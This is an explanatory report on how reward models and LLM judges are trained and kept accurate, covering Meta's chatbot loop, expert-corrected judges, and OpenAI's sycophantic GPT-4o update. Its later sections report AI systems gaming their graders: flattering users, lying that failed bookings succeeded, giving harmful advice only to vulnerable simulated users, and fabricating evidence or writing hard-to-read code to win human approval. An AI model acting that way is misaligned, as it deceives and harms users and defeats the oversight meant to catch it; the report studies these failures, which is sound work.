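A new version of the social chatbot has to pass several tests before release. The team runs standard benchmarks, automated safety checks and red-teaming, in which people try to provoke unsafe replies. It uses rules and prompted judges to measure things like false refusals, emojis and a preachy tone. It also calculates a reward-model win rate, the share of prompts for which the reward model scores the new version's reply above the old one's, with 50% meaning no difference.

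The final test is a seven-day trial on the live product, usually with 10% of traffic going to the new version and 10% to the current one. Engagement breadth is roughly the average share of days a user took part. Engagement depth is the average activity, such as messages sent, among users who took part. Because depth excludes users who didn't take part, a version that discouraged casual users could raise it without anyone chatting more.

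Before the launch, annotators also compared each new version with the previous one side by side. At each turn they saw a reply from both versions, and one of the two was chosen at random to continue the conversation. Across versions 2 to 7, they preferred the new version 51.3% of the time on average. The reward model's average win rate for the same versions was 56.3%. Like Anthropic's reward model, it correctly showed improvement but overstated the amount, with a margin over 50% about five times the annotators'.

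### Four reward models on four batches

The best evidence about the graders comes from four pointwise reward models that Nie and colleagues trained between September and December 2024, each on all the comparisons available at the time. They tested each model on four batches of comparisons and on all the data up to 29 December. The figures are the share of pairs on which the model agreed with the annotators.

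Static chats:

| Reward model trained on data up to | 23 Sept batch | 18 Oct batch | 18 Nov batch | 29 Dec batch | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 0.725 | 0.572 | 0.558 | 0.575 | 0.652 |
| 18 October | 0.715 | 0.721 | 0.557 | 0.555 | 0.672 |
| 18 November | 0.732 | 0.743 | 0.725 | 0.619 | 0.720 |
| 29 December | 0.742 | 0.735 | 0.754 | 0.742 | 0.746 |

Interactive chats:

| Reward model trained on data up to | 23 Sept batch | 18 Oct batch | 18 Nov batch | 29 Dec batch | All data |
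|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 0.608 | 0.503 | 0.500 | 0.513 | 0.573 |
| 18 October | 0.634 | 0.644 | 0.510 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 18 November | 0.645 | 0.624 | 0.628 | 0.546 | 0.632 |
| 29 December | 0.644 | 0.631 | 0.648 | 0.669 | 0.650 |

Most of the improvement in the last column comes from training on the later batches, which didn't exist when the team trained the earlier models. Accuracy in that column rose from 0.652 to 0.746 on static chats and from 0.573 to 0.650 on interactive ones. On the September static chats, which all four models had the chance to learn from, it rose only from 0.725 to 0.742. On the December static chats, it rose from 0.575 to 0.742.

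Each reward model did poorly on the next batch. The scores were 0.572, 0.557 and 0.619 on static chats, and 0.503, 0.510 and 0.546 on interactive chats. Guessing would score 0.5, so within four to six weeks a reward model was little better than guessing on new interactive chats. Meta released one new version of the chatbot in each of these intervals, which may account for part of the drop. Changes to the annotators' guidelines probably account for less of it, since the team kept them to a minimum.

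Training on the new batch restored the accuracy but raised it little further. On the newest static batch, the four models scored 0.725, 0.721, 0.725 and 0.742. On the newest interactive batch, they scored 0.608, 0.644, 0.628 and 0.669, a clearer but uneven rise. For static chats at least, retraining seems mainly to have maintained the grader's accuracy rather than steadily improved it.

A reward model can improve while its accuracy stays flat if the pairs it judges are getting harder, as they did in *Llama 2*. As the chat model improved, annotators rated a growing share of pairs as "negligibly better" or unsure. The final helpfulness reward model agreed with them on 80.7% of pairs where one answer was significantly better, but only 54.7% of these near-ties. If the pairs for Meta's social chatbot also got harder, a reward model whose accuracy stayed flat from batch to batch was improving,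 but Nie and colleagues don't report how close the pairs in each batch were.

The November model scored 0.619 on the December static chats, which is another hint of real improvement. The two older models scored 0.575 and 0.555 on that batch, about the same as on November's, so the December chats weren't simply easier. Some of what the November model had learned carried over to December, but this is a single instance, and the two batches may just have been similar.

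The high scores in the tables may also partly reflect memorization. The team kept the prompts it used for win rates separate from its training data, but Nie and colleagues describe no such separation within the four batches. If the reward models were tested on comparisons they had been trained on, memorization would produce much the same pattern, with high scores on every batch in the training data and low scores on later batches. The models can't have memorized everything, or they would have scored close to 1. Memorization can't have inflated the scores on later batches, because those comparisons were not yet in the training data. The best-supported finding in the tables is therefore that old graders did badly on new chats.

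### Why old judgments stop being enough

More judgments on old replies would not necessarily have helped. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, assume that a reward model can't reproduce people's standards exactly, so training finds the compromise that is most accurate on the answers common in the training data. When the chat model changes, different answers become common and a different compromise would be best, which even unlimited judgments on the old model's answers would not produce.

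Their remedy is to reweight the old judgments. Suppose that people have compared answers A and B, both from the old model. Write π(A) for the probability that a model gives answer A to the prompt. The comparison then counts in training with weight

*w* = π_new(A) π_new(B) / (π_old(A) π_old(B))

If the new model is three times as likely as the old one to write A and twice as likely to write B, the comparison counts six times. With enough data, the weighted training penalty matches the one that newly judged comparisons would have given. In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments on summaries and chatbot replies, this weighting beat standard training.

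Their bound on the remaining error is proportional to the largest weight, *W*, and shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons. If *W* doubles, keeping the same guarantee therefore takes about four times as many comparisons. The weights grow as the chat model moves further from the old one. An answer that the old model almost never wrote probably isn't in the data, so reweighting can't account for it.

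Other methods adjust the reward model while the chat model is training. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) feeds the reward model the chat model's internal activations, which change as the chat model does. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) updates the reward model on groups of replies that the chat model has just written. These methods may delay the need for new human judgments, but they can't show how people would judge a kind of reply that nobody has rated.

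Meta also ran reinforcement learning twice from the same chatbot, once with prompts from the latest version's traffic and once with prompts from earlier versions' traffic. The recent prompts gave 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. The comparison varied the prompts, not the judgments behind the reward model, so it is stronger evidence for collecting fresh cases than for labeling them. Similarly, Malik and colleagues found that reward models trained on unfamiliar prompts performed worse in reinforcement learning.

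### Three annotators per pair

Label noise makes it hard to see whether a new batch has improved a grader. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair in a sample from user traffic. They then trained reward models on three versions of the labels: only the pairs on which all three agreed, all three labels for every pair, or one label per pair drawn at random. They tested the models on randomly drawn single labels and on unanimous ones. The table gives accuracy in percent.

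| Training labels | Pointwise, single | Pointwise, unanimous | Pairwise, single | Pairwise, unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 59.01 | 66.84 | 59.10 | 67.08 |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.02 | 70.86 | 60.60 | 72.87 |
| All three labels | 58.94 | 70.59 | 61.50 | 72.08 |
| One random label | 60.18 | 70.96 | 60.70 | 72.50 |

The pointwise model trained on unanimous pairs gained 4.02 points on unanimous test labels and 0.01 points on single ones. A team that tested only on single labels would have concluded that the training had no effect.

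Noise alone should not have hidden the gain completely. If the reward model matched a randomly drawn label half the time on pairs where the annotators disagreed, the baseline's scores imply that the annotators were unanimous on about 54% of pairs. A gain of 4.02 points on those pairs should then appear as about 2.2 points on single labels. For the pairwise model, the same calculation gives an expected gain of about 3.1 points, but the actual gain was 1.5. The reward models may have become worse at predicting labels on disputed pairs. The shortfall may also be chance, which is hard to judge because Nie and colleagues don't give the number of test pairs.

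For training, single labels worked about as well as unanimous ones, which suggests using extra annotators only for the test set and collecting one label per pair for everything else. Skywork's results favored more careful judgments and so seem to conflict with this, but the difference in tasks may explain why. Meta's annotators judged how engaging a reply was, not whether facts or code were correct, and Nie and colleagues caution that factual tasks may need stricter agreement.

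Unanimous test labels have a drawback too. They come from the clearer cases, so they barely test how well a grader judges close calls, which become more common as a chatbot improves.

The experiment also adds to the doubt about the four batches. In this experiment the team split the data into training and test cases, and training improved accuracy on single labels by at most 2.4 points. In the batch tables, adding a batch to the training data improved accuracy on that batch by 12 to 17 points. Much larger batches or cleaner labels may explain the difference, but so would an overlap between training and test cases.

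### The failure of version 12

On 25 November 2024 Meta released version 12. Its reward-model win rate on prompts from user traffic was 70.7%, the highest of any version. In the live test, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9% (95% confidence interval −5.6% to −0.2%). Nie and colleagues attribute this to overoptimization, in which reinforcement learning had pushed the chatbot towards replies that the reward model couldn't score reliably.

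One warning sign had been version 12's win rate of only 43.7% on prompts from internal traffic, which comes from Meta's own testers and outside contractors. On those prompts, the reward model scored the old version's replies higher more often than not. The chatbot had apparently learned to score well on the kind of traffic that the reward model had trained on, without improving in general. There was no such sign in the pairwise model's results, which gave version 12 a 66.8% win rate on user traffic even though the chatbot hadn't trained against that model. The reward and pairwise models had learned from the same kind of judgments, so they may well have made the same errors.

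The team then set a 65% limit on win rates, with 60% as the ideal, and began treating a large gap between the two kinds of traffic as a sign of trouble. The results of the eight public versions show how well these rules fit.

| Version | Release | Breadth change (%) | Depth change (%) | Win rate, internal traffic (%) | Win rate, user traffic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Aug 2024 | −0.38 | +3.52 | 49.7 | 52.2 |
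| 9 | Sept 2024 | +1.73 | +1.38 | 59.4 | 53.6 |
| 10 | Sept 2024 | +2.09 | +3.8 | 65.8 | 63.7 |
| 11 | Oct 2024 | +4.47 | +18.2 | 63.7 | 66.5 |
| 12 | Nov 2024 | +0.05 | −2.9 | 43.7 | 70.7 |
| 13 | Jan 2025 | +2.12 | +19.4 | 57.3 | 58.8 |
| 14 | Feb 2025 | +8.8 | +11.2 | 57.3 | 68.1 |
| 15 | Mar 2025 | +0.41 | +5.0 | 50.3 | 55.7 |

Versions 11 and 14 were among the most successful, yet both exceeded 65% on user traffic. Version 14 did so after the limit was introduced, although Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 kept to it. The gap between the two win rates distinguishes version 12 more clearly. Its gap was 27 points, and the next largest was 11, for version 14. But with only one failure to learn from, many rules would have fitted equally well.

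Across the eight versions, the correlation between the win rate on user traffic and the change in depth is only about 0.1, though it would be about 0.5 without version 12. So a win rate may be a fair guide to progress until the chatbot starts to exploit the grader, but the team can't tell from the win rate alone when that has happened.

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, recommends watching for outputs with unusually high rewards but weak support from independent checks, and testing the trained system with something other than the reward model it trained on. *Llama 2* describes an earlier test of this second kind, which used another reward model trained on public preference data from many sources. It reports no divergence between its graders and people's preferences, and suggests that frequent updates to the graders might be the reason. Version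 12 failed in a loop that also updated its graders frequently, so frequent updates aren't enough on their own.

### What improved, and for whom

Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight public versions increased both breadth and depth. Their detailed results show only six, because version 8 gained depth but lost breadth, and version 12 gained breadth but lost depth. In four of the six (10, 11, 13 and 14), both gains were statistically significant. The largest single gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The share of replies that broke a character's instructions, as judged by a language model, also fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8.

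These substantial gains come from randomized tests on real users, which is stronger evidence of a better product than most flywheels have. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the judgments. Version 9 introduced images on request, which raised breadth by 1.7% in a separate test, about as much as the whole version gained. Version 10 added images that the chatbot creates unprompted, which Nie and colleagues name as the main source of its gain. Switching to a different reinforcement learning method added 1.5% in one test. Meta didn't compare the loop with and without fresh judgments, and seven days is too short to tell whether users' interest in a new version lasts.

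The results are also self-reported. Meta gives percentage changes but not the underlying levels of engagement, and nobody outside the company can repeat the tests. Some figures in the text of *CharacterFlywheel* don't match its appendix. The text reports that false refusals on user traffic fell from over 20% to under 5%, but the appendix gives 48.8% for version 9 and 20.4% for version 15. The text also describes a sharp rise in emojis in versions 11 and 12, but the appendix shows them in about 16% of replies, fewer than in version 10.

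The chatbots also did worse than the general-purpose Llama model of the same size on tests with correct answers. Version 7 scored 50.5% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model, and 66.6% on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, compared with 86.0%. Later versions recovered some of the loss in mathematics, but by version 14 the programming score had dropped to 55.8%. The annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were, so their judgments did little to train the graders to penalize an engaging reply with a wrong answer.

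Longer chats also don't necessarily mean that people are better off. A user may write more messages because they enjoy the conversation, or because they are lonely and find it hard to stop, and the depth measure counts both the same way. Nie and colleagues list well-being among the product's purposes but report no measure of it.

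## Prompted graders corrected by experts

Meta retrained its graders on every new batch of comparisons, but many companies leave the grader's model unchanged and edit only its prompt. The grader judges the system's outputs, an expert reviews some of its verdicts and corrects the wrong ones, and the company adds the corrections to the prompt as examples, rewritten instructions or stored rules.

### One cycle of correction

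LangChain, a company that sells software for building AI agents, offers this loop as a product. *Aligning LLM-as-a-Judge with Human Preferences* (Chase, 2024) explains that the software stores each correction, with an optional explanation, and adds it to the judge's prompt for later runs. LangChain's *How to Calibrate LLM-as-a-Judge with Human Corrections* gives the example of a support reply that a judge scores as helpful but an expert marks as unhelpful because it missed a policy detail. Neither post reports how much the corrections improved a judge, so they are useful only as descriptions of the method.

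An invented case shows the steps. Suppose that an online shop gives its judge these instructions:

> Read the customer's message and the reply. Write one sentence on whether the reply would solve the customer's problem. Then answer "helpful" or "unhelpful".

A customer writes that she has opened a pair of headphones, dislikes the sound and wants to return them. The chatbot tells her that she has 30 days and explains how to print a label. The judge rates the reply "helpful" because it is clear and answers the question. An expert knows that the shop doesn't take back opened headphones, so she changes the verdict to "unhelpful" and notes the reason.

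The team can add the whole case to the prompt as an example. Language models often learn a standard from a few examples, but one example doesn't show which feature mattered. The judge might become stricter about headphones, returns or short replies. A new instruction covers more cases: "Mark a reply unhelpful if it leaves out a condition that affects this customer." But the judge can't apply it without information about the shop's policies. A stored rule, "The shop does not accept opened headphones", supplies the missing fact, and the software can leave it out of the prompt unless a message is about returns.

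The team then runs the old and new prompts on held-out cases. The expert should label these cases before seeing the grader's verdicts. A reviewer who only corrects verdicts may let a doubtful one stand, which would inflate the measured agreement.

### EvalGen and criteria drift

This loop works best if experts know what they want before they start grading, but *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) found that they often don't. The paper introduced EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automated checks for a language model's outputs.

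EvalGen first has GPT-4 read the developer's prompt and suggest criteria, such as a word limit. The developer can edit these criteria. GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks for each one, either as Python code or as a prompt for a judge. Meanwhile, the developer gives some outputs a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the candidate that best fits these grades. A good fit means high coverage, the share of bad outputs that the checks reject, and a low false failure rate, the share of good outputs that they reject.

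Shankar and colleagues first tested EvalGen themselves on two tasks, using 16 graded outputs for each. They compared it with SPADE, an earlier tool that chooses criteria automatically. On 84 summaries of calls between doctors and patients, both tools caught 33% of the bad outputs and rejected 10% of the good ones. On 100 product descriptions, EvalGen caught 73% of the bad ones with four checks, and SPADE caught 49% with nine. Both rejected 39% of the good descriptions. At those rates, EvalGen's checks would flag about 36 bad descriptions and 20 good ones, so 16 grades were enough for a rough filter but not for a reliable grader.

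They then watched nine industry practitioners with experience building products with language models use the tool for up to 40 minutes each. The task was to check a model that picked out up to three well-known people or things from a tweet and described each in a sentence.

The participants had to grade outputs to work out the criteria they needed for grading. Their criteria changed as they saw more outputs, which is called criteria drift. Some added criteria when they saw a new kind of mistake, and others reinterpreted the criteria they had. Two participants required the extracted names to be proper nouns and at first failed any output with an exception. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to pass those in which most of the names were proper nouns.

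People also read the same criterion differently. The prompt told the model not to extract hashtags. One participant took this to mean that a tweet containing "#Nike" should not produce the entry "Nike", while another only wanted the hash symbol removed. EvalGen gave both a check for the symbol, which matched the second person's grades but not the first's. More grades would not have helped the first person, because all the candidate checks were based on the same misreading.

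Participants were asked on a seven-point scale whether the checks matched their grades. Their answers ranged from 1 to 6 and averaged 3.8. Many participants were still unsure of their own criteria.

One short session with nine people can't show how much criteria change over months of real work, and the criteria might have settled with more time. Shankar and colleagues doubt it, because participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs in front of them, and a new model would produce different outputs. They compare the participants to teachers who revise a marking scheme as they read more assignments.

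### When old corrections contradict new ones

Criteria drift can make stored corrections contradict each other. If one of the participants with the proper-noun criterion had saved every verdict as an example, the prompt might contain an early output with two proper nouns out of three, marked bad, and a later one just like it, marked good. Nothing in the prompt would show which standard was current. A team that keeps adding corrections and never removes any will collect more of these pairs, and its judge could get worse.

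When people's standards change as they grade, staying consistent with their earlier grades doesn't solve the problem. One participant in the EvalGen study twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. Grades given this way don't contradict the earlier ones, but they reflect a standard the person no longer holds.

Test labels also go out of date when the grading standard changes. If a new standard reverses 10% of the held-out verdicts, a judge that applies it perfectly will match only 90% of the old labels, while a judge that still applies the old standard perfectly will match all of them. A team that relies on those labels would therefore keep the wrong judge.

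Re-judging the old cases under the new standard corrects both the examples and the test. This takes less work if the team versions its rubric, the written set of grading criteria, and records which version each verdict was made under. When only the proper-noun criterion changes, the expert needs to re-judge only outputs with a mixture of names. The team can also avoid comparing scores from different versions as if they measured the same thing.

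Neither remedy helps when experts simply disagree. *GrowLoop* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Amap, Alibaba's map service, to judge how human a chatbot's replies sound. Three experts rated each reply as fatal, poor or good, and all three agreed on only 364 of 712 replies (51.1%). The system's judge must match the experts where they are unanimous. Elsewhere its verdict only has to be reasonable, which allows for real differences of taste but is hard to test.

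The GrowLoop rubric began with 50 conversations, each with four replies on which the experts were unanimous. In each round, a judge grades these 200 replies with the current rubric. Language models then look for patterns in the judge's disagreements with the experts and revise the rubric. To keep an edit from fixing only one case, the system sets aside the case that prompted it and accepts the edit only if it also resolves other disagreements of the same kind. Every addition must replace existing text, so the rubric can't grow into a list of exceptions.

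The final rubric brought the judge's agreement with the experts on the 200 replies to 86.0%. The judge still got 28 wrong, even though the replies were clear cases that had shaped the rubric. Lin and colleagues report that the judge also matched the experts better than existing methods did on cases kept out of this process.

Lin and colleagues note that rewriting the rubric eventually stops helping, because the 50 conversations contain only some of the ways a reply can fail. When a failure appears that no criterion covers, experts judge new cases, and the rewriting resumes from the current version of the rubric. They have completed this process only once. They leave two safeguards to future work: a fixed set of cases for comparing versions, and a procedure for going back to an earlier one.

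### How far a few corrections go

The gains from a small set of corrections are hard to measure. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) describes a judge that experts helped tune using 30 graded samples. Twenty supplied examples for the prompt, and the other ten were used to test the judge. Its average alignment with the experts rose from 0.80 to 0.86. The judge and the experts scored each sample 0, 0.5 or 1 on several criteria, so with ten samples, this gain is equivalent to little more than one score per criterion moving half a point closer to the expert's.

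If each grade is scored as right or wrong, a rise in agreement from 80% to 86% would need about 310 test cases per version to reach two standard errors, or fewer if both versions graded the same cases. A team with a few dozen corrections therefore can't tell whether its judge is still improving or has levelled off.

Small sets also make it easy to find a grader that fits by luck. *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic search for combinations of small fault detectors that agree with ten reference items. If those items had yes-or-no labels, a random grader would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten, so a search through several thousand would probably find a few. Zhang and colleagues therefore audit the result against reference items that the search never uses.

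Some graders revise their own prompts as they work, without human corrections. Jwa, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Becoming Experienced Judges*, had GPT-4.1 keep general notes on how to grade. For each case, the model uses the notes to write a tailored grading prompt, gives a verdict and criticises its own reasoning. It revises the notes after every four cases.

In a version that takes less work, the judge compares each pair of answers twice, in opposite orders, and uses the notes only if the two verdicts conflict. Jwa and colleagues tested this method on two benchmarks in which the judge sees an image, a question and two answers. They also tried the notes on cases with consistent verdicts. The table gives accuracy in percent.

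| Benchmark and type of case | Number of cases | Fixed prompt | With notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench, conflicting verdicts | 248 | 50.4 | 76.2 |
| Multimodal RewardBench, conflicting verdicts | 137 | 45.3 | 67.2 |
| VL-RewardBench, consistent verdicts | 999 | 66.0 | 73.4 |
| Multimodal RewardBench, consistent verdicts | 863 | 86.4 | 84.6 |

The notes helped most where the judge's verdicts had conflicted. In the last row, though, the number of correct verdicts fell from 746 to 730, so the notes must have turned at least 16 right verdicts into wrong ones. Using the notes only on conflicting cases avoids this, but leaves the judge's consistent mistakes uncorrected. On VL-RewardBench, 340 of the 999 consistent verdicts were wrong. An expert's corrections would be most valuable there, because the verdicts show no sign of uncertainty.

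Jwa and colleagues found that once the judge's notes passed a certain length, further text was mostly redundant and brought little improvement, so the model condenses the notes whenever they exceed 10,000 characters. The order of the cases also affected accuracy, which ranged from 71.3% to 77.6% across three random orders when the judge revised its notes on every case of VL-RewardBench.

For comparison, they ran TextGrad, an existing method that rewrites a prompt using labelled cases. On VL-RewardBench, 20 labelled cases raised accuracy from 62.9% to 73.0%. On Multimodal RewardBench, 40 labelled cases raised it only from 80.8% to 82.1%. The new prompts also made the judge more sensitive to the order of the answers. The share of consistent verdicts fell from 80.1% to 74.9% on the first benchmark and from 86.3% to 83.6% on the second.

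### Staff judgments at Airbnb

Judgments from Airbnb's support staff improved the chatbot but not its graders. Zhao and colleagues also retrained the chatbot on judgments from the older spreadsheet process, and the comparison shows how much the new loop added.

| Measure | Before retraining | Spreadsheet judgments | Judgments made at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents found in the top 75 | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 |
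| Helpfulness | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Overlap with the documents people cited | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Correctness of the reply | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

The spreadsheet judgments alone produced 60% of the gain in helpfulness. When the team turned off the automated filter that removes doubtful examples, the new judgments produced no better results than the spreadsheet ones for finding documents (0.670) or citing them (0.112). On those two measures, the filter may account for the new loop's entire advantage.

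Weaker models gained much more from the same judgments. Helpfulness rose from 0.373 to 0.636 for a model with 3 billion parameters, but only from 0.632 to 0.644 for one with 70 billion.

In a separate experiment with about 2,000 cases, some staff made their judgments while helping the customer and others made them afterwards. The delay made almost no difference to most judgments. But when staff listed knowledge that the chatbot had missed, reviewers agreed with them 76.5% of the time if staff made the list immediately and 63.9% if they waited. Zhao and colleagues recommend asking for that list on the spot when there is time and leaving the other judgments until later.

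Old judgments stayed useful at Airbnb. Retraining on both old and new judgments put more relevant documents among the top eight than retraining on new judgments alone, by 8% on older cases and 4% on recent cases. This may be because whether a document answers a customer's question changes less over time than people's views on what makes a good reply.

### User ratings at NVIDIA

Shukla and colleagues collected 1,224 ratings of NVIDIA's internal assistant, of which 729 were positive and 495 were complaints. They attributed 26 complaints to routing errors and about 16 to errors in rephrasing, the step in which the assistant rewords a question before searching. For instance, it expanded "RESS", the company's Real Estate and Site Services department, to "Resource Planning". They put the other 453 complaints (91.5%) in a category called "other".

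The team could therefore act on about 42 complaints, or 8.5% of them. The rest may still have had fixable causes, such as a failure to find the right document or a misreading of it. A thumbs-down doesn't show which part of the system failed, and finding out took more reading than the team could manage. The rephrasing figure is an estimate from 250 complaints. Shukla and colleagues also mention finding 10 bad rephrasings in those 250, which would imply about 20 in all.

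To fix the rephrasing, they chose four of these examples and had a large language model generate 5,000 similar questions. On 500 of these held out for testing, the retrained component scored 77.5% and the old one 73.8%, a difference of about 18 correct answers. The test questions all derived from the same four real questions as the training data.

Shukla and colleagues used a prompted judge to find routing errors. It flagged 140 questions, only 32 of which were errors. The team reports that the judge detected routing errors at a rate of 77%, but 77% is also the share of its flags that were wrong (108 of 140). LangChain's loop would have added those 108 false alarms to the judge's prompt as corrections. Shukla and colleagues describe no such step, so any improvement was in the assistant, not the judge.

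Even the routing test doesn't show that the corrections reduced errors. The old and new routers both scored 96% on cases drawn from a set of 761, made up of 729 original routes and 32 corrected ones. If the labels for the 729 were the old router's own choices, it would automatically count as right on 95.8% of the set. A new router that copied the old one and learned nothing from the corrections would also score about 96%. The number of original routes also matches the number of positive ratings, which suggests that the team treated a thumbs-up as proof that a question had gone to the right place.

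## GPT-4o's sycophantic update: when user ratings mislead

A thumbs-up shows that a user liked a reply. A team that treats it as proof that the reply was good will mislabel some cases, and a system trained on these ratings learns to please. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' ratings. The new version showed what AI researchers call sycophancy. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

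### What OpenAI changed and what its tests missed

OpenAI trains its updates by reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT, along with changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

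As a made-up example, suppose the main signal takes one point off for flattery, and three changes each add 0.4 points in its favor. Any one or two of the changes would still leave a net penalty, but all three together give flattery a net reward of 0.2 points, so training starts to encourage it.

OpenAI's earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem more simply to too much attention to short-term feedback. Neither account reports an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so how much the ratings contributed is OpenAI's estimate.

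Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual offline tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. It then gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. No test measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some of the experts who try out each new model by hand said its behavior felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and didn't name sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results than to the experts' impressions and released the update.

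The A/B test was a poor check on this update. Such tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn better ratings, so a good result was likely whether or not the replies had improved.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had convinced the company that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

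OpenAI then changed its release rules so that faults such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality can block a release even when the A/B results are good. An expert's impression can count as evidence of these faults. OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to hands-on testing, try some versions on volunteers first, and publish the known limitations of even small updates.

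### How a chatbot and its raters confirm each other

Suppose people ask a chatbot about business plans that all have a serious flaw. The chatbot can point out the flaw or praise the plan. 40% of users give a thumbs-up when it points out the flaw, and 80% do when it praises the plan. A grader trained on these ratings learns to predict a thumbs-down for criticism and a thumbs-up for praise. Its predictions match 60% of the ratings for criticism and 80% of those for praise.

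Reinforcement learning then pushes the chatbot towards replies the grader scores highly. If the share of replies that point out the flaw drops from 90% to 10%, the figures change as follows.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that point out the flaw | 90% | 10% |
| Replies that get a thumbs-up | 44% | 76% |
| Grader's agreement with users | 62% | 78% |

The grader's agreement with users rises by 16 points, although nobody has changed the grader, because the chatbot gives more of the replies whose ratings are easy to predict. The next round of ratings contains many more examples of praise followed by a thumbs-up, so a retrained grader again learns to associate the two. A held-out test made of user ratings would show progress throughout, and only somebody who knew about the flaws could see that the advice had become worse.

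*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) separates three quantities: whether an answer is correct, whether people rate it as correct, and what score the grader gives it. In the scaling experiments, overoptimization opens a gap between a small grader and the larger model standing in for people. In the business-plan example, the grader predicts the ratings as well as anyone could from the type of reply, and the gap is between the ratings and the truth. Collecting more ratings would only make the estimates of the 40% and the 80% more precise.

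### Simulated users and the vulnerable 2%

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied this loop before the GPT-4o update. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that Meta had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, then collected new conversations with the updated version.

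The simulated users asked the chatbot about bookings, political questions, personal troubles such as drug use, and whether to try something harmful. Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted to hear it. In the booking task, the booking software always failed, but the users couldn't see this. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip.

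At first every simulated user rewarded such replies. The team then made the therapy-style conversations more realistic by having only some users reward them. Background descriptions suggested that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognize them and gave harmful advice only to them. This happened even without descriptions that called them gullible. The harm would be hard to see in an average rating, because the other 98% of users got proper replies.

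Two remedies worked less well than Williams and colleagues expected. Mixing in standard safety data, even as 75% of the training examples, did little to reduce the harmful behavior in the therapy-style conversations. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and more often steered users away from booking at all, which the filter was less likely to catch.

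The users were language models with instructions on how to rate, so the study can't show how many real people reward harmful replies. Williams and colleagues admit that the ratings in the harmful-decision task are unrealistic, because the simulated users had a good experience whenever they made the harmful choice. The study does establish that a model can learn to identify a small group of exploitable raters through ordinary training, even when nobody sets that as a goal. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behavior.

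### When people accept more wrong answers

Wen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two models. One picked between two answers to a question about a long passage and gave an argument for its choice. The other wrote short programs. Real people judged answers from before and after the training, on 250 questions per task. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each reading question and could see the passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own test cases.

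For the reading task, the team tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. They had noticed that people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the dataset. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts.

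The training hardly changed how often the answers were correct, but people approved more of them. The false positive rate below is the share of wrong answers that people accepted as right.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | People's error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
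| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, people were wrong more often than they would have been by random guessing. They hadn't become careless, since they used the full three minutes with both the original and trained models, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the new programs. The trained reading model made up more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code that passed the simple tests people tried. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

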